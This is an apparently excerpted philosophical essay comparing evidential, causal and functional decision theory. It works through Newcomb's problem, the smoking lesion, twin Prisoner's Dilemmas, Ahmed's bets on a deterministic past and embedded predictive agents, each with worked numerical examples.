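Evidential and causal decision theory both value an option by its expected utility, and they differ only in the probabilities they use. Evidential decision theory values the cook's option of using the saucer by how well things go, on average, in the cases where he uses it, while causal decision theory values it by how well things would go if he used it today, with this egg.

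### Two sets of weights

Evidential decision theory gives an option A the value

V(A) = Σ P(w given A) × V(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w. A possible world is a complete way things might be, so it settles everything the agent cares about, and V(w) measures how desirable she finds it. P(w given A) is P(w and A) divided by P(A). This is Jeffrey's rule for the utility of a proposition in another form, but causal theorists usually write V for it and keep U for their own quantity.

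David Lewis proposed a causal formula in *Causal decision theory* (1981):

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K),

where the sum runs over what he called dependency hypotheses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, each K is a complete hypothesis about which of the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now, and how.

We can also group the worlds in the evidential formula by which dependency hypothesis K is true in them. The formula then becomes V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × V(A and K), which differs from the causal formula only in its weights. The evidential theorist weights each hypothesis by its probability given that the agent does A, while the causal theorist uses its probability before the agent does anything. The two formulas agree whenever doing A would be no evidence for or against any K.

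In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells gives the example of taking a bottle of wine to a dinner when you have forgotten whether your hosts are serving chicken or beef. White wine is worth 10 with chicken and −10 with beef, while red is worth 0 with chicken and 10 with beef. Your hosts may adapt the meal to the bottle, so the probability of chicken is 0.9 if you bring white and 0.3 if you bring red. The expected value of bringing white is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, and that of bringing red is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.

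To apply the causal formula we need hypotheses about the hosts. Eells gives none, but these fit his figures:

| What the hosts will do | Probability | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook chicken whatever you bring | 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Cook beef whatever you bring | 0.1 | −10 | 10 |
| Cook whatever suits the bottle | 0.6 | 10 | 10 |

The causal values are also 8 and 7, because your choice of bottle is no evidence about what sort of hosts you have.

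Now suppose the dinner is already in the oven. Someone told you last week what it would be, and although you can't recall it, a trace of the memory still affects which bottle you reach for. You are equally likely to take white or red. The probability of chicken is again 0.9 given that you take white and 0.3 given that you take red, so it is 0.6 overall. The evidential values are still 8 and 7. But now there are only two dependency hypotheses, chicken whatever you bring and beef whatever you bring, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The causal values are 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 for white and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for red. The evidential theorist therefore takes white and the causal theorist takes red, although the conditional probabilities are the same as before.

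### Counterfactuals and interventions

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981, first published in 1978) gives an earlier formula of the same kind as Lewis's. Gibbard and Harper start from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. They call a proposition of the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen" a counterfactual. The utility of A is the sum, over the possible outcomes O, of the probability of this counterfactual times the value of O. Robert Stalnaker had suggested the idea in a letter to Lewis in 1972. With dinner already in the oven, "if I were to bring white wine, there would be chicken" has a probability of 0.6, and so does "if I were to bring red wine, there would be chicken".

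The formula requires a fact about what would happen, and sometimes there may not be one. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, by Gallow, gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If you decline, perhaps neither "you would have lost $99" nor "you would have lost $100" is true. Both counterfactuals then have a probability of zero, so the formula gives the bet a utility of zero, the same as keeping your money. Lewis avoided this problem by using hypotheses that specify only what the chances would be. Heads would have had a chance of one half, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

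Even the chances may be indeterminate. James Joyce asked what the chance is that the extra child you never had would have grown up to be a dentist, and answered that there is none. He and Howard Sobel used a more general method called imaging. To suppose that you bring white, you take the probability of each world in which you bring red and move it to the world, or worlds, that would have been actual if you had brought white. With dinner in the oven there are four kinds of world:

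| | Chicken | Beef |
|---|---|---|
| You bring white | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| You bring red | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Imaging adds each entry in the lower row to the entry above it, so the probability of chicken is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. The evidential theorist instead deletes the lower row and divides the upper one by its total, so the probability of chicken is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

These causal formulas give the same values when there is a fact about what each option would lead to and the outcomes describe everything the agent cares about. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula and imaging still agree when there are only facts about the chances, provided the agent matches her beliefs to the chances and has no inside information about the future.

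The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws the distinction with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to their direct effects. If you find the ground wet during a drought, you learn something about the cause, perhaps that it has rained, but if you water the ground yourself, you learn nothing about the rain. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, uses ordinary conditional probability for the observation and a different probability for the action, and he equates this difference with the one between conditioning and imaging. To calculate the effect of an action, which he calls an intervention and writes do(a), you delete every arrow that leads into the action and leave the rest of the graph unchanged.

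*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes both theories in these terms. A hidden state s influences the agent's action a, and s and a together influence the agent's next observation e.

- Evidential: P(e given a) = Σ P(e given s and a) × P(s given a)
- Causal: P(e given do(a)) = Σ P(e given s and a) × P(s)

Savage's theory, they point out, works with either set of probabilities, so somebody has to specify which to use.

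An experimenter should delete the arrows into a variable she sets from outside the system, because its usual causes no longer matter. But an agent who is deciding doesn't act from outside the system. The graph that Everitt and colleagues use has an arrow from the hidden state s to the action a because facts about the agent affect what it does. The causal theorist ignores this arrow, arguing that an action under my direct control should not change my beliefs about things it does not affect. An evidential theorist can answer that an action that is more likely in some hidden states than in others is evidence about the hidden state, however direct my control over the action.

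### Causing something and influencing it

Some theorists explain causation in terms of control instead of the reverse. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) describes this as the central idea of the interventionist approach, which Pearl developed mathematically and James Woodward philosophically. On this approach, X is a cause of Y if X gives one some control over Y, meaning that in some situation, intervening to change X may change Y. The control is full if the change in Y is certain.

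It is circular to define causation in terms of control and control in terms of causation. Interventionists define both by what happens when something sets one variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. This definition still relies on causal knowledge, because knowing which mechanisms stay unchanged requires a causal model. But an agent who has such a model can use it to work out what she controls.

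The consequences an agent controls may differ from the effects of her decision. Gallow discusses a case of Brian Hedden's in which you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock at it. If you throw yours, it will knock the first rock aside and break the window, and you will have wasted some energy. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whether or not you throw. Gallow says you would be responsible for the breakage but have no control over whether it happens, and every version of causal decision theory implies that you should not throw.

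Control can also fail to pass along a chain of causes. In an example based on one of Beckers's, a switch sets a number to 5 or −5, and a display shows the number without its sign. The switch changes the number, and changing the number can change the display, but the switch can't change the display, which shows 5 either way.

An agent may also care about something that her decision does not cause. In another of Hedden's cases, you would like to go for a walk before dinner and you would like cake for dessert, but dessert is already made. Lewis's formula includes the walk even though the walk doesn't cause itself, because the formula evaluates the act together with each hypothesis. A causal theorist therefore doesn't have to ignore the walk. Gallow assigns a value of 4 to a walk with cake, 2 to either one alone and 0 to neither. If the probability of cake is ½, walking is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2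 = 3 and staying at home is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

Even in causal decision theory, then, being an effect of the decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for a consequence to matter to the choice. The theory requires influence, meaning that the consequence, or its chance, varies with what the agent does.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the formulas disagree comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Suppose its predictions are correct for 99 per cent of the people who take one box and 99 per cent of those who take both,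 and that you know all this.

| | It predicted one box | It predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we measure utility in dollars, the evidential values are

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The causal theorist considers two dependency hypotheses, that the opaque box is full whatever you do and that it is empty whatever you do. Let p be your credence that the box is full.

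- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

In the causal comparison, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one whatever the value of p, so you don't need to know p or the predictor's accuracy to choose. Accuracy does affect the evidential comparison, but with these sums, taking one box has the higher evidential value as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore think that problems of this form are common, because employers judge in advance whether a worker will be trustworthy and parents guess what their children intend. A Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin has the same structure.

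Causal theorists say that people who take one box confuse news with influence. Learning that you had taken one box would be good news, because it would mean that the million is almost certainly there, but taking one box doesn't put it there. Lewis accused his opponents of "managing the news", meaning that they choose an act to get good news about something they cannot control.

Evidential theorists can point out that if a thousand people take one box, about 990 of them get the million, and they average $990,000. If another thousand take both, about 990 of them leave with $1,000, and they average $11,000. Causal theorists accept these figures but reply that the two groups were not offered the same thing, since 990 of the one-boxers had a full box and only 10 of the two-boxers did. Among people with a full box, those who took both got $1,000 more, and the same is true among people with an empty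 one. On this view, rational people do worse because they have the bad luck to face a predictor that rewards irrationality.

This reply explains the averages, but it does little to help an agent who knows beforehand that she will be one of the unlucky ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can say that an agent who expects to meet such a predictor should train herself in advance to take one box. The training will influence the prediction, and on the causal view an act's effects are the reason to do it. Once the boxes are in front of her, taking both is still the better act, even if her training prevents it.

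Each side is right about its own question. Given that you take both boxes, you should expect about $11,000, and if you take both, you will have $1,000 more than if you had left one behind. The second claim depends on how we read "if you had". Suppose the predictor is infallible and you have just left with $1,000. Gallow notes that many people can hear two sentences as true: if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would be rich, and if you had taken one box, that box would still have been empty. The causal theorist needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything the choice does not influence. Playing again won't show which reading is right, because someone who takes one box the next day and finds the million has faced a new prediction, just as the cook who tries the saucer the next day has a new egg.

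The main disagreement is therefore about what an account of the untaken option should get right. Causal theorists can cite formal results in their favour, such as Michael Nielsen's 2024 proof that only causal decision theory respects the value of information, but an evidentialist may doubt that both sides mean the same thing by "the value of information". Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent one box, so almost half favoured neither. Some later theorists, including proponents of functional decision theory, accept the one-boxer's choice but look for a link between decision and consequence that is neither causal nor merely evidential.

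### The smoking lesion

In Newcomb's problem the evidentialist at least gets rich. The smoking lesion is a case of the same form in which almost everyone sides with the causal theorist. Imagine a world where smoking is harmless, and people who smoke get cancer more often only because a gene causes both. (Everitt and colleagues find this confusing, because smoking does cause cancer, and prefer a parasite that makes its hosts want to pet cats.)

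Suppose the gene works by giving people an urge to smoke, and half the population feels the urge. Of those who feel it, 60 per cent have the gene and 80 per cent smoke. Of those who don't, 10 per cent have the gene and 20 per cent smoke. Within each group, people with the gene are as likely to smoke as people without it. So 50 per cent of smokers have the gene, compared with 20 per cent of non-smokers and 35 per cent of people overall. Suppose also that everyone with the gene gets cancer, which has a value of −100, and that smoking has a value of 10 for anyone who does it.

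| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | 10 − 0.50 × 100 = −40 | −0.20 × 100 = −20 |
| Causal value | 10 − 0.35 × 100 = −25 | −0.35 × 100 = −35 |

The evidential formula implies that you should give up a harmless pleasure to avoid learning that you probably have the gene. This looks like a mistake, because giving up the pleasure doesn't change whether you have the gene.

Eells defended the evidential formula by pointing out that the agent already knows whether they feel the urge to smoke. If you feel the urge, that alone raises the probability that you have the gene to 0.6, and smoking doesn't change it further. Smoking is then worth 10 − 60 = −50 and not smoking is worth −60. If you don't feel the urge, the probability is 0.1 whether or not you smoke, and the values are 0 and −10. In both cases the evidential theorist should smoke, as the causal theorist does. Philosophers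 call this argument the tickle defence, after the felt urge.

The same reply works for the wine. If you notice your hand going to the white, the probability of chicken is 0.9 whichever bottle you take, so white is worth 8 and red 1. If you notice it going to the red, white is worth −4 and red 7. On both theories, you should then follow the pull. The original evidential comparison of 8 with 7 was between taking white with one memory and taking red with a different memory. Similarly, the average for Hyperion's fighting covered only cases in which he had not heard that Artemis was coming.

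Eells extended the argument beyond felt urges to all the reasons behind a choice. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists two of his main premises: that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent knows this and is sufficiently aware of all three. If so, a gene can affect the choice only through things the agent already knows about, and the choice itself gives the agent no further evidence about the gene.

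These premises require a great deal of self-knowledge. The online essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes agents that use their preferences to choose but can't observe them, so they can learn what they want only from what they do. The defence fails for such agents, and those that follow evidential decision theory sometimes choose an act to avoid finding out what they want. The essay admits that this is bad design. Too much self-knowledge also causes trouble, because an agent that knows all its own reasons may be able to work out what it will do. Its other options then have a probability of zero, and V is undefined for them. Everitt and colleagues exclude this by requiring that the agent's model always leave some uncertainty about its actions. Lewis's formula has the same problem, since V(A and K) is also a conditional average. He replied that no dependency hypothesis settles what the agent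 does, but that doesn't help an agent that is certain, for other reasons, that it won't do A.

Eells also applied his defence to Newcomb's problem, and concluded that one should take both boxes while keeping the evidential formula. This works if the predictor relies on inclinations that the agent can notice in itself, because the final choice then gives no further evidence about what is in the box. It doesn't work if the predictor also foresees last-minute changes of mind. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time even about people who know their own inclinations, the evidential values remain 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. An evidentialist can therefore consistently smoke and take one box, because knowing her own inclinations removes the correlation in the smoking case but not the one in Newcomb's problem.

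### Preference has the same two readings

So far, the two sides could agree about how good each consequence is and disagree only about how decisions are linked to consequences. But the disagreement can also arise within the ranking of consequences. In *Three kinds of preference*, Schwarz distinguishes two meanings of "I prefer X to Y". The causal reading compares how good things would be if X were true with how good they would be if Y were true. The evidential reading compares how good you can expect things to be, given that X is in fact true, with how good you can expect them to be, given that Y is.

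In the world with the gene, you should evidentially much prefer "I have no urge to smoke" to "I have an urge to smoke", because the probability that you have the gene is 0.1 without the urge and 0.6 with it. Causally, you should be indifferent as far as cancer goes, because removing the urge wouldn't remove the gene. Neither proposition is a decision, but we still can't rank them until we know whether to count what the urge indicates or only what it causes.

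The two readings coincide for propositions specific enough to settle everything that matters to the agent, such as "I have the urge, I smoke and I stay healthy". If agents rank only propositions this complete, the dispute is entirely about control. But people usually rank less complete propositions, such as having an urge or the ground being wet, and Jeffrey's theory allows preferences over any proposition. Ranking these less complete propositions already answers part of the question that an account of control must settle.

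Schwarz shows that choices need not reveal causal preferences, even though the causal theorist thinks people should choose what they causally prefer. Economists therefore can't always avoid the question by inferring preferences from choices, as they often hope to. In Schwarz's example, a highly reliable predictor has predicted which of three options you will take, and your choice doesn't affect the prediction.

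| | It predicted A | It predicted B | It predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Take B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Take C | 5 | 10 | 9 |

If you think the three predictions are equally likely, A is worth about 5.3, while B and C are worth 8 each. You causally prefer B to A, as you do whenever the probability that the predictor predicted C is above 1/11. But if you then lean towards B, you become more confident that the predictor predicted B, because it is reliable, and A becomes the better option, worth 11 against B's 10. If you lean towards C instead, B soon looks better than C, and you then move from B to A as before. Once you lean towards A and become confident that the predictor predicted A, no other option is worth more. If you are rational, you therefore end up taking A, even if you began by causally preferring B.

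In Newcomb's problem it didn't matter when you fixed the probability of the prediction, because taking both boxes was $1,000 better whatever the probability was. Here the causal formula gives different advice at the start and at the end of deliberation. The agent's choice reveals a third kind of preference, which depends on how her beliefs change as she deliberates. Schwarz says he doesn't know how to recover her probabilities and utilities from this preference. The change in her beliefs also depends on which options she thinks she has, so an observer who wants to learn her preferences from her choices has to know what she thought she could do.

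## What does a decision settle when the world is deterministic?

Newcomb's predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. In a deterministic world, the state of things at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later, so another event can match an agent's choice with no chance of error. The simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a program. Suppose you are a deterministic program that wants money only for itself. Someone copies you exactly, puts the copy in a distant room and gives both of you identical inputs. Each of you must cooperate or defect, and neither can communicate with the other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use these payoffs for a similar game between psychological twins:

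| Your payoff | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. A causal theorist reasons as before that defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever the probability p that the copy cooperates, because nothing you do influences the copy. If you reason this way, so does the copy, and each of you leaves with $1,000. An evidential theorist advises you to cooperate, because you can expect $1,000,000 given that you cooperate and only $1,000 given that you defect. Self-knowledge weakened the evidential link for the smoker, but it does not weaken the link between your choice and the copy's, because the copy shares every step of your reasoning, including the final decision.

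Two of the four cells in the table can't occur, since the copies always do the same thing. The causal theorist knows this and does not expect the cell with $1,001,000 to occur, but she thinks that if you were to defect, the copy would still do whatever it is going to do.

With p at 0.01, the causal theorist values defecting at $11,000. But as you become sure that you will defect, you also become sure that your copy will, so p falls to zero and the causal value of defecting falls to $1,000, which is what you get. Her calculation is then right about the act you take. The dispute is about cooperating, which she now values at nothing, although every program that cooperates with its copy gets $1,000,000. Her opponents think that she underrates cooperating, as the gloomy cook underrated the saucer, and defecting gives her no evidence that she does.

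### Writing on a distant whiteboard

Suppose each room also has a whiteboard. If you write a shopping list on yours, the same list appears on the copy's board, however far away it is and before any signal could reach it. You can reliably get a particular word onto the copy's board by writing it on your own. You could never make the two boards differ, even if someone offered you a fortune to do it. One can argue from this that you control what the copy writes, although nothing passes between the rooms.

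A causal theorist can answer that a reliable match is not enough for control. A barometer's needle moves with the weather, but pushing the needle doesn't bring sunshine. The cases differ, though, because pushing the needle breaks its match with the weather, while your board will match your copy's whatever you decide to write. Only outside interference, such as someone grabbing your arm but not the copy's, could break that match. So the disagreement is about whether to treat your decision like a push on the needle, which would change your board and leave the copy's as it was, or as part of the process that produces what is written on both.

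Much of the strangeness of control at such a distance comes from taking "you" to mean one body in one room. If "you" means the program, you are in both rooms, and it is not odd that the program's output appears in both without either body acting on the other.

This second description is also more accurate when the match is only partial. Two strangers may reason about a simple game in the same way and both cooperate, but they would produce different drawings if asked. The small piece of reasoning they share settles what both do in the game, and it would be misleading to say that one stranger controls the other. Similarly, a predictor may be able to tell whether you will take one box or two without knowing what you would write on a whiteboard.

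### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares build a decision theory on this idea. They treat an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function that maps beliefs and goals to an action. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. They need not influence each other or even have a common cause, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently.

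Functional decision theory values an option by supposing that the agent's decision function returns it. If V is the utility of the outcome and F is the output of the function on the agent's present inputs, the three theories choose the action a that maximises different expected values:

- Evidential: E(V given Act = a)
- Causal: E(V given do(Act = a))
- Functional: E(V given do(F = a))

The "do" is Pearl's intervention. The causal theorist applies it to the physical act, while the functional theorist applies it to F, which has arrows to every place where the function runs or is modelled. In the game between copies, setting F to "cooperate" makes both copies cooperate and is worth $1,000,000, while setting it to "defect" is worth $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent's function, so the prediction also varies with F, and the two options have the same values as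 in the evidential calculation.

The gene in the smoking case does not compute anything about the smoker's decision, so its probability is the same whatever F is. The functional theorist therefore smokes without relying on the tickle defence, while still taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her notes depend on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different if it had shown something different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

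They also describe a case in which the functional and evidential theories disagree even if the agent knows herself perfectly. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether it does and predicts whether you would pay if you received a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you will refuse. The letter explains all this. Once you have the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so the evidential theorist pays. Causal and functional theorists refuse. Paying does not affect whether the house has termites, and people who would pay do worse on average. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. People who would refuse lose an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. People who would pay lose the same amount to termites and also pay $1,000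 in the other 99 per cent of cases, so they lose an average of $10,990.

The functional method has a difficulty that the causal method avoids. A function that returns "cooperate" on a given input does so by mathematical necessity, so it could no more return "defect" on that input than 6288 + 1048 could equal 7337. To evaluate defecting, the agent must therefore reason from a logically impossible supposition, which philosophers call a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning is functional decision theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

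An agent cannot avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if it used a different function, because Newcomb's predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its real function predicts the other function's behaviour instead, which brings back the impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison fits an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do, because the agent is also reasoning about an open question. It helps less when the answer is known, since few mathematicians have firm views about what else would be true if 7 were even.

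### When do two systems compute the same function?

The philosophers William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz have objected that it is unclear when two physical systems compute the same function. Suppose a machine in the other room prints 0 whenever yours prints 1, and 1 whenever yours prints 0. If 0 means "cooperate" on that machine and 1 means "cooperate" on yours, the machines compute the same function but write the answer differently. If 1 means "cooperate" on both, they compute opposite functions. The second machine's circuits could be the same in both cases, so the difference seems to lie in how people read the symbols.

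Which description is correct may not matter for choosing an act. You need to know what the other machine will physically do for each output of yours, and you can work that out from a wiring diagram, whatever the symbols mean. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they speak of a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that one could instead say the decision-makers depend on each other. Their predictor needs only an accurate model of the agent's function and doesn't run the function itself.

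This works well for copies and wiring diagrams, but many cases are less clear. Suppose there are three versions of Newcomb's predictor, each right 99 per cent of the time. One simulates the agent's reasoning step by step, another studies her past choices, and the third looks at her handwriting, because people with sloping letters happen to take one box. A functional theorist takes one box against the simulator and both against the handwriting expert, since handwriting is like the gene. It isn't obvious what she should do against the predictor that studies past choices, because it's unclear whether a record of what her reasoning has produced counts as a model of that reasoning. The predictor's accuracy doesn't settle this, since all three are equally accurate.

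The functional theorist needs a graph that settles such cases, and the theory takes that graph as given. Causal decision theorists do the same, but Pearl has worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such method for subjunctive dependence and call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. So the objection remains, but as a doubt about how an agent could find out what depends on its function.

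### Betting on the past

The case of the copies involves a second agent, and a causal theorist may suspect that this agent is the source of the strangeness. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives a case without that agent. Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it, and Alice must take one of two bets that P is true. Bet 1 risks $1 to win $10, and Bet 2 risks $10 to win $1. Before she chooses, Bob tells her that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her now to take Bet 2.

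| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Take Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Alice is certain that the world is deterministic. If she takes Bet 2, the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. She can work this out before she bets, and it seems plain that she should take Bet 2.

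The causal formula ranks the two bets the other way. P is about the past, which Alice can't influence, so the formula uses the same probability p for P whichever bet she takes.

- Bet 1: 10p − 1 × (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: 1 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is, so a causal theorist takes it, even though she is certain to lose it and would be certain to win the other bet. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed concludes that the case refutes causal decision theory. His argument assumes soft determinism, the view that people can make genuine choices even if the past determines what they choose, so a causal theorist can't simply answer that Alice has nothing to decide.

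Causal theorists can reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that the winners faced better options. On this view, everyone who takes Bet 2 would have won $10 with Bet 1, because P is true for them. But in Newcomb's problem it is possible to take both boxes and find the million, as a few people do, whereas nobody could take Bet 1 when P is true.

In another case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the same calculation leads the agent to give up a chance to live. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for the man tomorrow. Death has perfectly predicted whether the man will stay or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the right city. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which would give him a 50 per cent chance of survival. If the man is a causal theorist, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he calculates that picking the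 city more likely to be safe gives him at least that chance without the coin. He therefore refuses the coin, although he believes that he is certain to die without it.

### What has to give way?

If the actual past and the actual laws entail that Alice takes Bet 1, a situation in which she takes Bet 2 must have a different past or different laws. Lewis thought that we normally keep the past almost entirely the same and imagine a small violation of the laws just before the act. This approach works for most decisions, but here it leads Alice to take Bet 1.

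A causal theorist could instead keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. If Alice were to take Bet 2, the past would have been such as to cause her to take it, and P would have been true. Usually the differences in the past would be microscopic and nobody would care about them, but Alice cares whether P is true because her payoff depends on it.

Another reply is that the meaning of "if I were to take Bet 2" depends on context. Ordinarily, when we discuss what Alice can bring about, we hold the past fixed. When the bet is about what the past determines, the relevant reading lets the past vary, and on this view Alice should use that reading. This fits how people speak, but a decision theory needs a rule for choosing the reading other than picking whichever one gives the sensible answer.

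A causal theorist might also ignore the cases in which the agent does something that the past rules out. When Alice evaluates Bet 1, she ignores the cases in which the past determines that she takes Bet 2, which leaves a loss of $1. When she evaluates Bet 2, she ignores the opposite cases, which leaves a gain of $1. But if a Newcomb predictor works by calculating what the past and the laws will make the agent do, the same rule excludes every case in which the prediction is wrong, so the causal theorist has to take one box.

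Letting the laws vary also causes problems. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, calls Ahmed's argument a powerful challenge and sets out two problems, one about the laws and one about the past. Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* contains a version of the problem about the laws. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws, such as Newton's, hold without exception. You can endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down. Your evidence favours D, so you should presumably raise your hand.

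Suppose, to add some figures, that you get $1 if you are right and are 90 per cent sure of D. You think it equally likely that D is true and the past determines that you endorse it, and that D is true and the past determines that you deny it, so each has a probability of 0.45. Now hold the past fixed and let the laws give way whenever you imagine an act that they rule out:

| | D, and determined to endorse (0.45) | D, and determined to deny (0.45) | D is false (0.10) | Value |
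|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse D | right | D would fail: wrong | wrong | $0.45 |
| Deny D | D would fail: right | wrong | right | $0.55 |

Denying D comes out 10 cents better, which matches the 0.10 probability that D is false. Dividing the 0.90 differently, instead of into two 0.45s, would give the same difference. So on this method you should deny the laws even if you are 99.9 per cent sure of them.

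Elga argues that the problem affects every suppositional theory, that is, every theory that values an option by how probable various outcomes are on the supposition that you take it. No such theory can recommend both endorsing D here and taking both boxes in a suitable Newcomb problem. In one such problem, raising your hand means taking one box, and the predictor fills that box if the past, run forward by the laws in D, leads to a raised hand. If D keeps its probability of 0.9 whichever act you suppose, the box is full with a probability of at least 0.9 on the supposition that you take one box, and at most 0.1 on the supposition that you take both. Taking one box is then worth at least $900,000, and taking both is worth at most $101,000. Holding the past fixed would avoid this result, but would bring back the wrong answer about the laws.

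The authors of that argument's rivals have tried to keep both answers. 

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* keeps Lewis's framework but makes the truth of certain counterfactuals depend on facts about the actual world, so that a causal theorist can bet sensibly on the laws. On this approach, whether you would be right to deny D depends on the laws that actually hold, even if the situation you imagine breaks them.

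In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz makes the more radical suggestion that perhaps we shouldn't evaluate an option by looking at possible situations in which the agent takes it. Savage's tables don't require this, since they only need an outcome for each pair of state and option. If the columns are "D is true" and "D is false", endorsing D is right in the first column and worth $0.90, and denying it is worth $0.10. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is still $1,000 better in every column.

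This gives both answers that causal theorists want, but some cells describe impossible combinations, in which the agent performs an act that the past and the laws rule out. A causal theorist who accepts such cells can hardly object to functional decision theory merely because it relies on impossible suppositions. The tables also don't help Alice, because if the columns are "P is true" and "P is false", Bet 1 is still $9 better in each.

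Ahmed draws the evidential conclusion. He pictures Alice as choosing between two roads that were always separate, one on which P was always true and one on which it was always false. He thinks it misleading to picture a decision as a fork in a road, with one past and several futures.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of agents that choose in roughly this way. Standard theories of learning agents separate the agent from its environment. The agent revises its beliefs about the environment when it observes something, but it does not treat its own actions as evidence about what the environment is like. An embedded agent instead has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and it revises them after its own actions as well as its observations.

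If h is the history so far, a is an action and e is the next observation, the embedded agent predicts e with

P(e given h and a) = Σ w(λ given h and a) × λ(e given h and a),

where the sum runs over universes λ and w is the weight the agent gives each one. The action appears twice. Inside each universe it may influence what happens next, and in the weights it is evidence about which universe is the real one. An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected reward according to these predictions. As in evidential decision theory, the agent must give every action some probability.

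In the paper's version of the game between copies, both agents get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Suppose an agent is fairly sure, but not certain, that the other agent resembles it, and gives these weights to four universes:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

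Given that the embedded agent cooperates, the other agent cooperates with probability 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the embedded agent cooperates. An agent that ignored its own action as evidence would assign a probability of 0.5 to the other cooperating, whichever action it took itself. It would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect. Neither action influences the other in any of the four universes. The actions are linked only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, and Meulemans and colleagues call this link informational, not causal.

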